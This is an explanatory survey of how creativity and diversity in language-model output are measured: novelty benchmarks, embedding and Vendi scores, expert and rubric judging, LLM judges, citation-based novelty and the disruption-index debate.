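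NoveltyBench also has a score that combines variety with quality. It assumes a user who reads the answers in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability 0.8:

utility = Σ 0.8^(i−1) × vᵢ / Σ 0.8^(i−1)

Here vᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, or zero if the answer repeats an earlier one. The ratings come from a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. If the reward model gave the river a 6 and the thief an 8, the utility would be (6 + 0.512 × 8) / 2.952, or about 3.4. If the thief came second, the utility would be 4.2, because an impatient user would be more likely to reach it.

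### How to fool them

Paraphrasing is the easiest way to raise a distinct-n score without adding ideas. Changing the second answer to "Our hours run past like water", for example, would raise distinct-2 from 0.62 to 0.87. Random strings of letters would score close to the maximum of 1. Long texts score lower, whatever they are about, because they reuse common phrases such as "of the".

Embeddings handle paraphrase better, but neither the average distance nor the Vendi score checks whether an answer makes sense. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) therefore adds a quality rating for each item. NoveltyBench's results show why this is necessary. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, gave the most varied answers, averaging 6.74 different ones in ten. But its utility was 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27, even though GPT-4o averaged only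 2.88 different answers.

The Vendi score also depends on choices that aren't visible in the final number. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes a family of versions, some more sensitive to rare items and others to duplicates. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) studied websites that people built by describing them to an AI system. One version of the score gave an effective number of 12.0 designs among 73 sites, which rose to 16.3 when the program compared only the top part of each page. Sorting the same 73 sites into types and counting those gave 6.0 or 8.0, depending on the formula.

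*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin et al., 2025) checked several measures against human judgement. Eleven people decided whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Embedding distance correlated with the majority verdict at .78, a vocabulary measure at .63, and NoveltyBench's classifier at .60. The classifier's result is disappointing because Zhang and colleagues built it after concluding that simpler measures missed what users care about. In their own test, it agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 pairs according to the main text, or 71% according to the appendix.

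Language models did best when Jain and colleagues told them which differences matter for each kind of task, with correlations of .90 to .94. But each kind of task had only 15 pairs, and some pairs came from prompts that asked for the same differences the judges looked for, which probably made judging easier.

### How alike models' answers are

The best-known evidence of sameness is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). It tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with ChatGPT, collecting 50 answers to each request from each model. For the 25 models it reports in detail, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the identical motto for a self-help page.

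These figures are much higher than the similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 between random pairs of answers, partly because the random pairs mostly answered different requests. Any two sensible answers to one request will share a topic and some vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues call the random pairs a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline. The four metaphors above have an average similarity of 0.82, even though they contain two distinct ideas.

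In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by measuring how similar answers to the same request were when they expressed different ideas, such as a river and a thief. In answers from 43 of the original models, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. So the models do repeat ideas, but the embedding figures exaggerate how much.

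The two papers also disagree about the metaphors. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time and saw two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver. Of the answers from the 43 original models, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% a weaver.

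They conclude that the two-cluster description is wrong, and that there is one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. This seems right, but it hardly makes the models look more varied, because many of the rare metaphors came from answers that listed several. Among the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, 85.1% used the river.

Time may be an unusually bad case, since it was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of people might converge on that comparison too. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot, but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

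### Comparisons with people

NoveltyBench has a small human baseline, for which eight of its authors each answered 100 of the benchmark's 1,100 prompts. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, whereas all five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Sixteen of the 20 models tested averaged fewer than four different answers out of ten.

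Zhang and colleagues report that larger models in a family often give less varied answers than smaller ones, but GPT-4o's answers were slightly more varied than GPT-4o-mini's, and the largest Llama model's were more varied than the next largest's. These models are now old, and their low scores were partly due to how the researchers prompted them. When three of the leading models could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one, their answers were about as varied as the human ones.

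Comparing eight answers from one model with one answer from each of eight people doesn't show that a model is less varied than a person. As Zhang and colleagues point out, any one person asked eight times would probably name the same car every time. The comparison does make sense if one model is going to advise eight people.

*Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 80 app and web page design tasks. Each task had two briefs with the same goal but different industries and content. A program rated the difference between two designs from 0 to 1. It had been trained to ignore superficial changes, such as new text, icons or spacing.

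| Measure | Models | Human designs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Originality: average difference from other models' designs for the same brief | 0.592 | 0.764 |
| Creative range: average difference between the designs for a task's two briefs | 0.581 | 0.902 |
| Appropriateness: share of the brief's criteria met | 93.4–99.2% | 98.0% |

The models' designs met the briefs but looked alike, and no model came close to the human figure for originality or range. But the 0.764 measures how much human designs differ from the models' designs, so it doesn't show how much human designers differ from one another.

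The gap in range is even harder to interpret. Several designers produced the human set by adapting published designs from online galleries, so the two human designs for a task may come from different people with different sources, while each model pair comes from a single model. The human average of 0.902 is higher even than the 0.811 for one model's designs on two unrelated tasks, which suggests that it partly reflects differences between designers. Rusia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how much a single designer repeats themselves. They all work for Kombai, a company that develops AI products for interface design, so an independent replication would be valuable.

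GPT-6 Astra had the highest originality of any model, at 0.646, and the lowest range, at 0.472. It uses one distinctive style for nearly everything. It still has the best overall score, which is half appropriateness and half diversity. The diversity score is 90% originality and only 10% range. If the two were weighted equally, Astra would drop from third to fourteenth of the 15 models on diversity.

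### Better stories that are more alike

People's writing can also become more alike when a model helps them. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) gives an early and clear example. Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had access to AI.

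Stories by writers with access to one AI idea were rated 5.4% more novel than stories by people working alone, and those by writers with access to five ideas were rated 8.1% more novel. Ratings of usefulness, which meant suitability for the audience and the prospect of becoming a published book, were 3.7% and 9.0% higher. Writers with low DAT scores gained the most, and those with high scores gained little.

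But the stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared the embedding of each story with the average embedding of the others in its group. On a scale of 0 to 100, similarity was 0.87 points higher than in the unaided group when writers received one idea and 0.72 points higher when they received five. Similarity scores among the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so each increase was roughly a tenth of that range. The stories probably became more alike because writers stayed close to the ideas they received. Their stories were about 5% more similar to GPT-4's ideas than the unaided stories were.

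Each rater read six stories, so a plot that dozens of writers used could still seem new. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but together they produce a narrower range of stories.

Later work gives clearer evidence that AI use reduces variety than that it makes individual work more creative. In Lai and Beaty's study, answers from human–AI pairs were also less varied, but they seemed more original only because they were longer. Length is less of a concern in Doshi and Hauser's study, which had an eight-sentence limit. *One Tool, One Taste?* claims that websites built with AI show the same trade-off between individual creativity and collective diversity.

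### One output, one model or all users

These results are compatible because they describe different things, each of which can improve while another gets worse. A rating of one story describes that story, the Hivemind's within-model figures describe a model's tendencies, and Doshi and Hauser's similarity scores describe what a group of users produced.

A model might pick one of ten good plots at random for each request. A user who asks for three plots will probably get three different ones, but a million users will get only ten in total. Another model might base a plot on each user's life and repeat it whenever that user asks. Each user would find it monotonous, but a million users would get a million plots. The first model would score as more varied on a test that repeats the same prompt without personal details, so the test would mislead anyone concerned about variety across culture as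 a whole.

Using several models increases variety only if the models differ from each other. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the variety of metaphors within each model's answers and in the pooled answers of all 15 models. They borrowed this method from ecology, where researchers distinguish the diversity of species within one site from the diversity across a region. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery increased one embedding-based measure of variety by 66% within models and by 175% in the pool.

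The number of ideas changed much less. A language model labelled each answer by its core idea, and the effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. The poet prompt did reduce the share of the most common idea, from 48% of the answers that the labeller could classify to about 35%. Even so, most of the increase in the embedding measure may reflect new wording.

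### When the same answer is right

Low diversity counts against a system only when several answers would be equally good. For some questions, variety is a fault. A model that names a different country each time it is asked for the largest Spanish-speaking one is wrong most of the time, and a patient who asks twice about a safe dose should get the same answer both times.

Jain and colleagues sort tasks into eight types according to what may vary. A question with one correct answer allows no meaningful variation. In a math problem, such as finding the number of divisors of 196, the method can vary but the answer should not. Answers about why Isaac Newton is famous can take different factual perspectives without changing the facts. All the creative elements of a riddle or story can vary. The judges in their study used these definitions, so they would not reward a model for giving different answers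 to the same math problem.

Most benchmarks simply leave such questions out. For the larger part of NoveltyBench, GPT-4o selected 1,000 real requests that seemed to allow several good answers. Its choices matched the researchers' labels on 85% of a sample of 100. Design Creativity Bench leaves the style and layout open but checks each design against a list of requirements.

Selecting prompts doesn't settle borderline cases such as the best car to buy. If one car is the best choice for most people, recommending it every time is good advice, and a model that names eight cars for variety gives some users worse advice. But buyers have different needs, and Zhang and colleagues worry that a consistent model may impose a single view on all of them. A better response might be to ask what the buyer needs, but a test of repeated answers to a fixed prompt gives no credit for asking.

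More variety is not always better, even when a task clearly calls for it. NoveltyBench asks models to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, and the five GPT-4o rolls printed in the paper all fall between 13 and 17, which looks too narrow. But ten rolls of a fair die produce only about eight different numbers on average, because some numbers repeat. A model that gave ten different numbers every time would get the highest possible count of distinct answers without behaving like a fair die.

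## Creativity as the verdict of judges and rubrics

One way to assess a story's creativity is to ask people who know about stories. A good judge considers novelty and quality together, and can recognize a surprise that depends on understanding the plot, which word counts and embedding distances cannot detect. But ratings are opinions, and it is often hard to tell what they are based on.

### The Consensual Assessment Technique

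The American psychologist Teresa Amabile turned judges' opinions into a research method in 1982. Her Consensual Assessment Technique defines a product as creative "to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is creative". These observers are people familiar with the field. Jeffries (2012) points out in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* that they need not know why a product is creative, as long as they agree that it is.

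Amabile worked in social psychology and wanted to find out which conditions help or hinder creativity. Existing tests brought out lasting differences between individuals, which were a nuisance for her purpose. She preferred tasks that need little special skill, such as making a paper collage. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, set out the rules for the judges:

- They have roughly equal experience of the field.
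- They work alone, without training and without a definition of creativity.
- They rate the items relative to one another, and not against the best work ever made.
- Each of them sees the items in a different random order.
- If the task is new, they also rate technical quality and, where it applies, aesthetic appeal.

Most of these rules help exclude other explanations for agreement among the judges. If researchers taught the judges a definition of creativity, agreement might show only that they had learned it. If every judge saw the items in the same order, they might agree because they all became stricter or more tired at the same point. The additional ratings let researchers check whether the judges distinguish creativity from neatness or beauty.

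When judges rate items relative to one another, the reference set includes the rest of the batch as well as everything the judges have read before. A poem that earns four out of five among schoolchildren's poems might earn one among published ones. This isn't a problem when a researcher compares two groups in one study, as Amabile did. But it complicates ranking AI systems, because adding a strong new model to the batch should lower the older models' ratings, and scores from different studies can't be compared.

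### When judges agree for the wrong reason

Hennessey and colleagues hold that thirty years of research have shown the technique to be reliable and valid. Under Amabile's definition, a work is creative if the judges agree that it is, so once they agree there is little left to prove. But their agreement isn't enough to show that a poem is new and valuable, because judges can agree about some other quality. If ten judges all favoured longer poems without noticing it, they could follow every rule above and agree closely, and their ratings would rank the poems by length.

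Researchers can measure length and correct for it, but a taste the judges share is harder to remove. A panel of academic painters in 1860s Paris might well have agreed that the early Impressionists couldn't paint. Hennessey and colleagues reasonably accept that all such judgements are specific to a time and place, but this means the result depends partly on the choice of panel.

Evidence from outside the panel would help validate judges' creativity ratings. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) state that these ratings predict real-world creative achievement. But they cite Silvia and colleagues, who studied ratings of answers to divergent-thinking tests, which is weak support for ratings of novels or engineering designs.

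Even the figures for agreement need care, because they rise with the number of judges. If two judges' ratings correlate at r on average, the reliability of the average rating from k judges is

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2008) compared expert poets with college students as raters. The reliabilities below come from the summary in *A Scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019), and the last column is calculated from the formula.

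| Judges of more than 200 poems | Reliability of the average | Implied correlation between two judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 poets | .83 | about .33 |
| 106 students | .94 | about .13 |
| 10 students | .53 | about .10 |

The 106 students look more reliable than the poets, although any two students hardly agreed. About 21 such students would have been enough to reach .70, the reliability researchers usually accept. Averaging many ratings cancels the quirks of individual judges, so the high figure isn't false, but averaging doesn't remove quirks that all the judges share.

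### Experts and other readers

Whether a panel needs experts depends on the work. In Amabile's 1982 research on children's collages, even psychologists reached an inter-rater reliability of .73, compared with .88 for art teachers. The psychologists may have agreed this well because almost everybody knows what a collage is. Lay and expert ratings agree better on short stories than on poetry. Cseh and Jeffries also describe research by Kaufman and others in which people with some training could replace experts on a writing task but not on an engineering design task.

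In another study, students and professional critics ranked films in much the same order, but the critics gave considerably lower marks. One explanation is that critics have seen more films, so fewer things strike them as new. Similarly, someone who seldom reads poetry may find a worn-out image fresh. Lay readers would then be poor judges of a poem's novelty, even though they can tell whether they enjoyed it.

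Experts aren't always the right judges of appropriateness. If a story is for teenagers, a teenager's opinion of it may matter more than a professor's. Doshi and Hauser's finding that AI ideas improved people's stories came from 600 raters who weren't chosen for literary expertise. The finding therefore reflects the opinions of ordinary readers, and a panel of editors might have disagreed.

### Fourteen questions about a story

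A rubric replaces the single verdict with a list of criteria, so readers can see where two stories differ and a second panel can repeat the procedure. But whoever writes the list decides in advance what creativity consists of, which Amabile had deliberately avoided.

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, the best-known rubric for AI fiction. Eight people who teach, study or write fiction and drama proposed 126 ways of measuring creativity in a story, and the researchers grouped these into 14 yes-or-no tests. Two of the tests are "Is the story an original piece of writing without any cliches?" and "Does the story show originality in its form?" Judges explain each answer in a few sentences, and a story's score is the number of tests it passes.

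The tests are grouped under Torrance's four headings, but some of the headings have changed meaning. Fluency, which in Torrance's own tests is the number of relevant ideas, here covers pacing, coherence, literary devices, the balance of scene and summary, and whether the ending feels "natural and earned". Only three of the 14 tests come under originality, so the total reflects craft at least as much as novelty, and a skilful but conventional story could in principle pass the other eleven.

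To try out the rubric, Chakrabarty and colleagues took 12 stories from the *New Yorker* and had GPT-4 summarize each plot in one sentence. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from that sentence. Ten new experts, among them lecturers, literary agents and writers with degrees in creative writing, read the stories in shuffled groups of four without the authors' names. Three experts judged each group, giving 2,016 verdicts in all. The table shows the percentage of "yes" verdicts for five of the tests and for all 14 together.

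| Test | *New Yorker* | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believable world | 94.4 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 16.7 |
| Earned ending | 91.7 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 8.3 |
| No clichés | 91.7 | 19.4 | 44.4 | 2.8 |
| Meaning below the surface | 88.9 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 2.8 |
| Original form | 63.9 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| All 14 tests | 84.7 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 8.7 |

The experts also ranked the *New Yorker* story first in 89% of their assessments. Claude did better than GPT-4 at building a believable world but worse at avoiding clichés, a difference that a single rating would have hidden.

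### How much the gap proves

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the study's design may have widened it. Professional editors had already chosen the human stories from many submissions, while each model supplied one story per plot. The study included no amateurs, so it can't show how an ordinary person's story would have scored.

The models also tended to write too little, so the researchers had them expand their drafts, up to 20 times, until each was within 200 words of the original's length. This was sensible, since readers may favour longer texts, but it may also have damaged the stories. One expert complained of endings in which the action keeps falling and then levels off, and another of stories that kept repeating themselves, as one might expect when a finished story is stretched.

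The experts read the stories without authors' names but still attributed more than 80% of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stories to AI, though they more often took Claude's for an amateur's. A reader who suspects early on that a story is by AI may mark the rest more harshly. But the signs the experts mentioned were mostly literary faults that could justify lower marks on their own, such as meaningless metaphors and characters who explained their feelings at length. Because the same readers judged the stories and guessed their origin, the study can't show how much of the gap came from suspicion.

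The experts agreed only moderately on individual tests, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.41 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their totals across all 14 tests correlated at 0.69, which is why Chakrabarty and colleagues recommend using the tests together. But much of that correlation comes from the gap between *New Yorker* stories, which passed about 11.9 tests, and the models' stories, which passed about 3.1. Even if the experts' totals had been uncorrelated within each group, and scattered by about two and a half tests around the group's average, this gap would have produced a correlation of about 0.69. The rubric clearly separates published stories from the output of 2023 models, but it may be much worse at ranking stories of similar quality, which a comparison of current models requires.

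Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric is also biased towards Western literary taste. They note that a test that rewards new forms may undervalue a writer who works inventively within a strict traditional one.

All three models are long out of date, so their pass rates don't describe current models. Evidence from expert readers is more limited for newer models. In the small follow-up to the Saakyan study, professional writers were still less likely to call an expression creative if it came from GPT-5 or Claude 4.1. That suggests the gap hadn't closed by 2025, but judgments of single expressions can't be converted into a pass rate for whole stories.

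### Replacing the judges with software

Chakrabarty and colleagues put one expert's assessment of one story at half an hour and $20. At that rate, a benchmark with 15 models, 100 stories from each and three experts per story would take 2,250 hours and cost $90,000.

They therefore had the same three models apply the rubric, and compared the answers with the experts' majority verdict. The average Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two sets of verdicts, was 0.02 for GPT-3.5, 0.04 for GPT-4 and −0.01 for Claude. The models evidently couldn't tell which stories the experts would admire, even though the two groups of stories were very different. Judging by the pass rates, a program that passed every *New Yorker* story on every test and failed all the others would have scored roughly 0.5.

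Other automatic judges learn from human ratings. Ocsai, which researchers use mainly for the Alternative Uses Task (AUT), is a language model fine-tuned on answers that people had rated, so that it can predict how people would rate new ones. Such a scorer reproduces the taste of those raters, including any shortcuts they shared. Even if it is accurate on people's answers, it may not be accurate on a language model's, which may be longer and more polished than those in its training data.

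Asking a judge to choose between two texts avoids the problem of deciding what a 7 out of 10 means. EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a public leaderboard, uses a language model to make such comparisons with a list of criteria. Leaderboards of this type convert wins into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual scale, if one system's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

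1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 76% of comparisons, and a 380-point lead to winning about 90%. The ratings measure how consistently the judge prefers one system, not how much better its stories are. If a judge slightly prefers ornate prose and one model always writes ornately, that model can gain a large lead from a trivial difference.

### Three results in a thousand

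The most quoted result from an automatic judge comes from *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025). In early 2025, the researchers gave the AUT to 14 models, asking for 100 uses of each object, and sent the answers to OpenScoring, the online service that runs Ocsai. OpenScoring gave each use an originality score and each list an overall score. The researchers converted these scores into percentiles using the answers of 151 people from the earlier comparison with GPT-4.

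Every model beat the average person, with mean percentiles between 66 and 78. But only 3 of their 1,061 responses, or 0.28%, reached the top 10% of human scores. Since 10% of people are in the top 10% by definition, Haase and colleagues conclude that people are about 36 times as likely to produce a standout idea.

That conclusion depends on what counts as a "response". The preprint's tables suggest that each response is a whole list of ideas. For example, GPT-4o has 56 scores for the prompt that asked for creative uses, which matches four lists for each of 14 objects and is far fewer than the number of separate ideas it gave. A list of 100 uses can contain several brilliant ones and still have an ordinary overall score. If that score is roughly an average, long lists will also seldom score very high or very low. The people in the benchmark gave about seven uses per object, and averages of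 seven ideas vary almost four times as much as averages of 100 when the ideas vary independently. Some people would therefore reach the top 10% simply because their lists were short. The 0.28% figure shows that models' long lists rarely have outstanding overall scores, but it doesn't show how often models have outstanding ideas.

Another weakness of the benchmark is that those 151 people named uses for a fork and a rope, and only the fork is among the objects Haase and colleagues list. A model's percentile for a brick or an umbrella is therefore based on people's answers about other objects.

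The question in the title also remains open. On five of the objects, GPT-4 averaged 3.22 for originality in March 2023, and the corresponding average in 2025 was higher, at 3.67. Haase and colleagues count this as no improvement because the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .059), but with so few objects the comparison could detect only a very large change.

Scores also depended on the instructions. Lists averaged the 71st percentile when the prompt allowed silly or strange ideas, and the 63rd when it required practical ones. Because the scorer rates originality, a model gets no credit for making its ideas practical. The paper nevertheless describes the models as above average in usefulness, a claim the scores can't support.

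### What a model responds to when it rates originality

Laverghetta and colleagues investigated what such ratings are based on. They used solutions that STEM undergraduates had proposed to practical problems, such as helping people with learning impairments retain information. At least three raters with engineering training had already scored each solution for originality, and the researchers treated the combined scores as correct. They then recruited 80 people with STEM degrees and kept the ratings of 72. These people rated a selection of the solutions for originality, and for uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness, the three indicators that Guilford's group had used in 1953. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did the same. About half of the people first saw three sample solutions with their scores, and the researchers ran each model with and without the samples.

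The human raters treated uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness as related but distinct. Each correlated moderately with originality, and no two of the four ratings correlated above .67. Without samples, GPT-4o-mini's originality ratings followed uncommonness and remoteness much more closely than cleverness. With the samples, its originality ratings correlated with the other three, including cleverness, at up to .99, so its four ratings were nearly the same number. Claude 3.5 Haiku's ratings also converged, but less strongly, and by one measure cleverness was not the weakest predictor of its originality ratings.

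If originality ratings mainly follow uncommonness, they are another rarity proxy, but without the counts that made the earlier one checkable. A model asked whether a solution is uncommon has no count of how many students proposed it. It can only draw on its training text, so outsiders again can't inspect the reference set. One student suggested putting flashcards on a phone's lock screen. GPT-4o-mini's explanation praised the unusual application but described using a lock screen for learning as somewhat familiar, without indicating what it was comparing the idea with.

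However, the correlations don't prove that the models worked out originality from rarity. The prompt required all four ratings in one reply, starting with originality. A language model writes each token based on the tokens before it, so the originality rating may have influenced the other three. Asking for each rating in a separate conversation would help distinguish the two explanations.

The models' originality ratings predicted the reference scores well, correlating with them at .60 and .67 without samples and .74 and .76 with samples, compared with .44 and .47 for the newly recruited people. Laverghetta and colleagues describe this as stronger predictive validity combined with weaker construct validity. A judge can rank ideas correctly without separating the qualities that are supposed to make up originality, but it is then likely to misjudge ideas that have one of those qualities and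 lack another, such as an idea that is rare but stupid.

The comparison with people is less one-sided than it looks because the human figures come from individual ratings. If two raters correlated at .3 (an invented but realistic figure), the average of ten raters' scores would correlate with the reference scores at about .77. One model did roughly as well as a small panel might have, at far lower cost.

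The two models' ratings also correlated with each other at .73 to .88. Amabile's method would treat agreement this strong among human experts as evidence of creativity. It is much weaker evidence when it comes from two language models, because they learned from overlapping text and may have picked up the same shortcuts. Adding a third model to the panel would do little to fix this shared bias.

### Where a model can stand in for an expert

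The .76 came from short solutions to practical problems, and the near-zero results came from stories averaging 1,400 words. The studies also used different models, so length may not explain the whole difference. But Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that GPT-4 had earlier shown some ability to rate texts of under 100 words, and that this ability didn't carry over to their stories. A judge of a long story has to notice whether the ending follows from the beginning, or whether a character has a purpose beyond advancing the plot.

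Results on single expressions are also encouraging. Saakyan and colleagues found that leading models were much better than chance at picking out the phrases that professional writers called creative, though they had more trouble with phrases that didn't fit their context. An editor could use such a model to list promising phrases, then read them in context.

For anything longer, it makes sense to test the judge on the kind of text it will rate, including texts of similar quality, since separating magazine fiction from weak drafts is too easy. The test also needs repeating when new models appear, because models used as judges can favour their own writing, and developers can train a system to score well with a particular judge. At the 2023 rates, three expert readings of each of 50 stories would cost $3,000, a small sum to spend to avoid ranking systems by scores that experts disagree with.

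## Novelty and insight in research

A scientific result is not a discovery if someone else has already published it, whereas a story can be original even if someone abroad has written a similar one. Research results must therefore be compared with everything known, and no evaluator can search all of it. Databases hold tens of millions of papers, and researchers also know many things they have never published. Evaluators instead use smaller substitutes, such as citation records, the memory of a few experts, or a list of problems with no known solution.

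### Unusual pairs of journals

One proxy treats a paper's reference list as a record of what its authors combined. Uzzi et al. (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, applied it to 17.9 million papers. They counted how often papers published in the same year cited each pair of journals together, then compared the count with what chance would produce. To estimate chance, a program swapped citations between papers at random while keeping the number that each paper gave and received. Each pair of journals then gets a score:

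z = (observed count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

If papers cite two journals together 30 times, and the shuffled counts average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the pair's z-score is −2. Uzzi et al. call pairs with negative scores novel because they occur less often than expected by chance. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 when paired with *Experientia* and −17.67 when paired with *Life Sciences*.

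The median z-score of a paper's journal pairs measures how conventional the paper is, and the 10th percentile measures its novelty. A paper counts as novel if the 10th percentile is below zero. Suppose a chemist cites seven articles from seven journals, six of them chemistry journals that often appear together and one about beekeeping. That makes 21 pairs, 6 of which include the beekeeping journal and have negative scores. The 10th percentile is the third-lowest score, which is negative, so the paper is novel. The median is the eleventh-lowest score, which belongs to an ordinary chemistry pair, so the paper can also be highly conventional.

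Papers with both features were the most likely to become "hits", meaning the 5% with the most citations after eight years. For papers published from 1990 to 2000, the hit rates were:

| | Novel | Not novel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More conventional than most | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional than most | 5.33% | 2.05% |

This pattern fits the idea that creative work needs both novelty and a firm basis in accepted ideas. But citations measure attention, which is only loosely related to quality, and the novelty score describes the reference list rather than the idea. The chemist may have cited the beekeeping journal only to say where the wax came from. Conversely, a paper with a conventional reference list can contain a new idea. Uzzi et al. mention that Newton similarly presented his laws of gravitation in familiar geometry, although his newly developed calculus had helped him reach them.

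The score also depends on the length of the reference list. One odd reference among n appears in 2/n of the pairs, so it can reach the 10th percentile only if the list has about 20 references or fewer. A paper with 40 references needs two or three odd ones. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) also criticizes the method for ignoring differences between fields and between journals. And a language model that writes papers could easily raise the score by adding unusual references, without having a new idea.

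### The disruption index and the missing references

The disruption index, or CD index, uses the citations a paper receives later. Researchers usually look at the five years after publication and count three groups of later papers. F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. The score is

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

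and runs from −1 to 1. Suppose one later paper cites only the paper in question, seven cite it together with some of its references, and two cite only the references. The score is (1 − 7)/10, or −0.6, and researchers would say that the paper consolidates earlier work. If seven had cited it alone and one had cited both, the score would be 0.6. The assumption is that people stop citing the older work because the new paper has replaced it.

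If the database has lost the first paper's reference list, it can't count any later paper as citing those references. B and R are then zero, and all eight papers that cite the first paper count towards F. The score becomes 8/8, or 1, the highest possible.

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average disruption score of papers and patents had fallen steeply since the middle of the twentieth century. According to The Economist, they analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and their findings came up in Congressional hearings and White House speeches. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that most of the decline comes from missing references. They found about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a disruption score of exactly 1. A software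 bug had left these out of the published histograms, but the averages included them.

In SciSciNet, an open database that Holst and colleagues used alongside the original data, 97% of the papers scoring 1 had no recorded references. When the researchers opened random samples of such papers and patents, they found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references. Reference lists are missing more often from older records, so older work gets more false scores of 1. Without the papers scoring 1, the decline for papers almost vanished, and the decline for patents shrank substantially.

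Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the critics' data is worse than their own. About a fifth of the SciSciNet works they could classify were not research, and the sample included obituaries, picture books and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Forty-eight of the critics' 100 sampled papers also appeared in Web of Science, the database behind the 2023 results, and 45 of those had properly recorded references there. More importantly, when Park and colleagues excluded SciSciNet papers without references, average disruption still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also applied the critics' statistical correction to the Web of Science papers and found a fall of 0.082, close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

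*Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026. The critics had softened their title to "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", but their university, Vrije Universiteit Brussel, still says in its announcement that almost the entire decline disappears. INSEAD, Park's business school, says that the decline remains large. Missing references clearly inflate some scores, and Park and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that they explain everything. But their own figures show that the average depends heavily on a small share of papers. Papers scoring exactly 1 make up only 4.3% of their Web of Science sample, yet they contribute 0.043 to its average, slightly more than the 0.040 quoted for an average paper.

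The index might also fall for other reasons. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) blame citation inflation. As reference lists grow, later papers have more chances to cite something on an earlier paper's list, which increases B and R and lowers the score. The Economist reports that their reanalysis suggests disruption may even have increased between 2005 and 2015. In *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023), Macher, Rutzer and Weder also dispute the decline for patents. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) reports that they found many missing citations, and that correcting for these showed rising disruption in several fields central to information technology.

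Even a perfect citation record would only show what later authors chose to cite, which isn't quite the same as how new the idea was. Citations also take years to accumulate, so no one can use the index to judge a proposal that a language model has just written.

### Asking experts at first glance

Experts can judge a research proposal straight away. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues had natural language processing researchers rate proposals without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human experts' ideas averaged 4.84. The model's ideas also scored higher for excitement and did not differ significantly in feasibility.

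The ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which looked up related papers and then wrote about 4,000 short ideas per topic. A program removed near-duplicates, which left about 5% of the ideas. The model expanded these into full proposals and compared them in pairs over five rounds to find the strongest. The system's high score therefore reflects a large search followed by selection, and the removal of about 95% of the ideas as near-duplicates shows how often a single model repeats itself.

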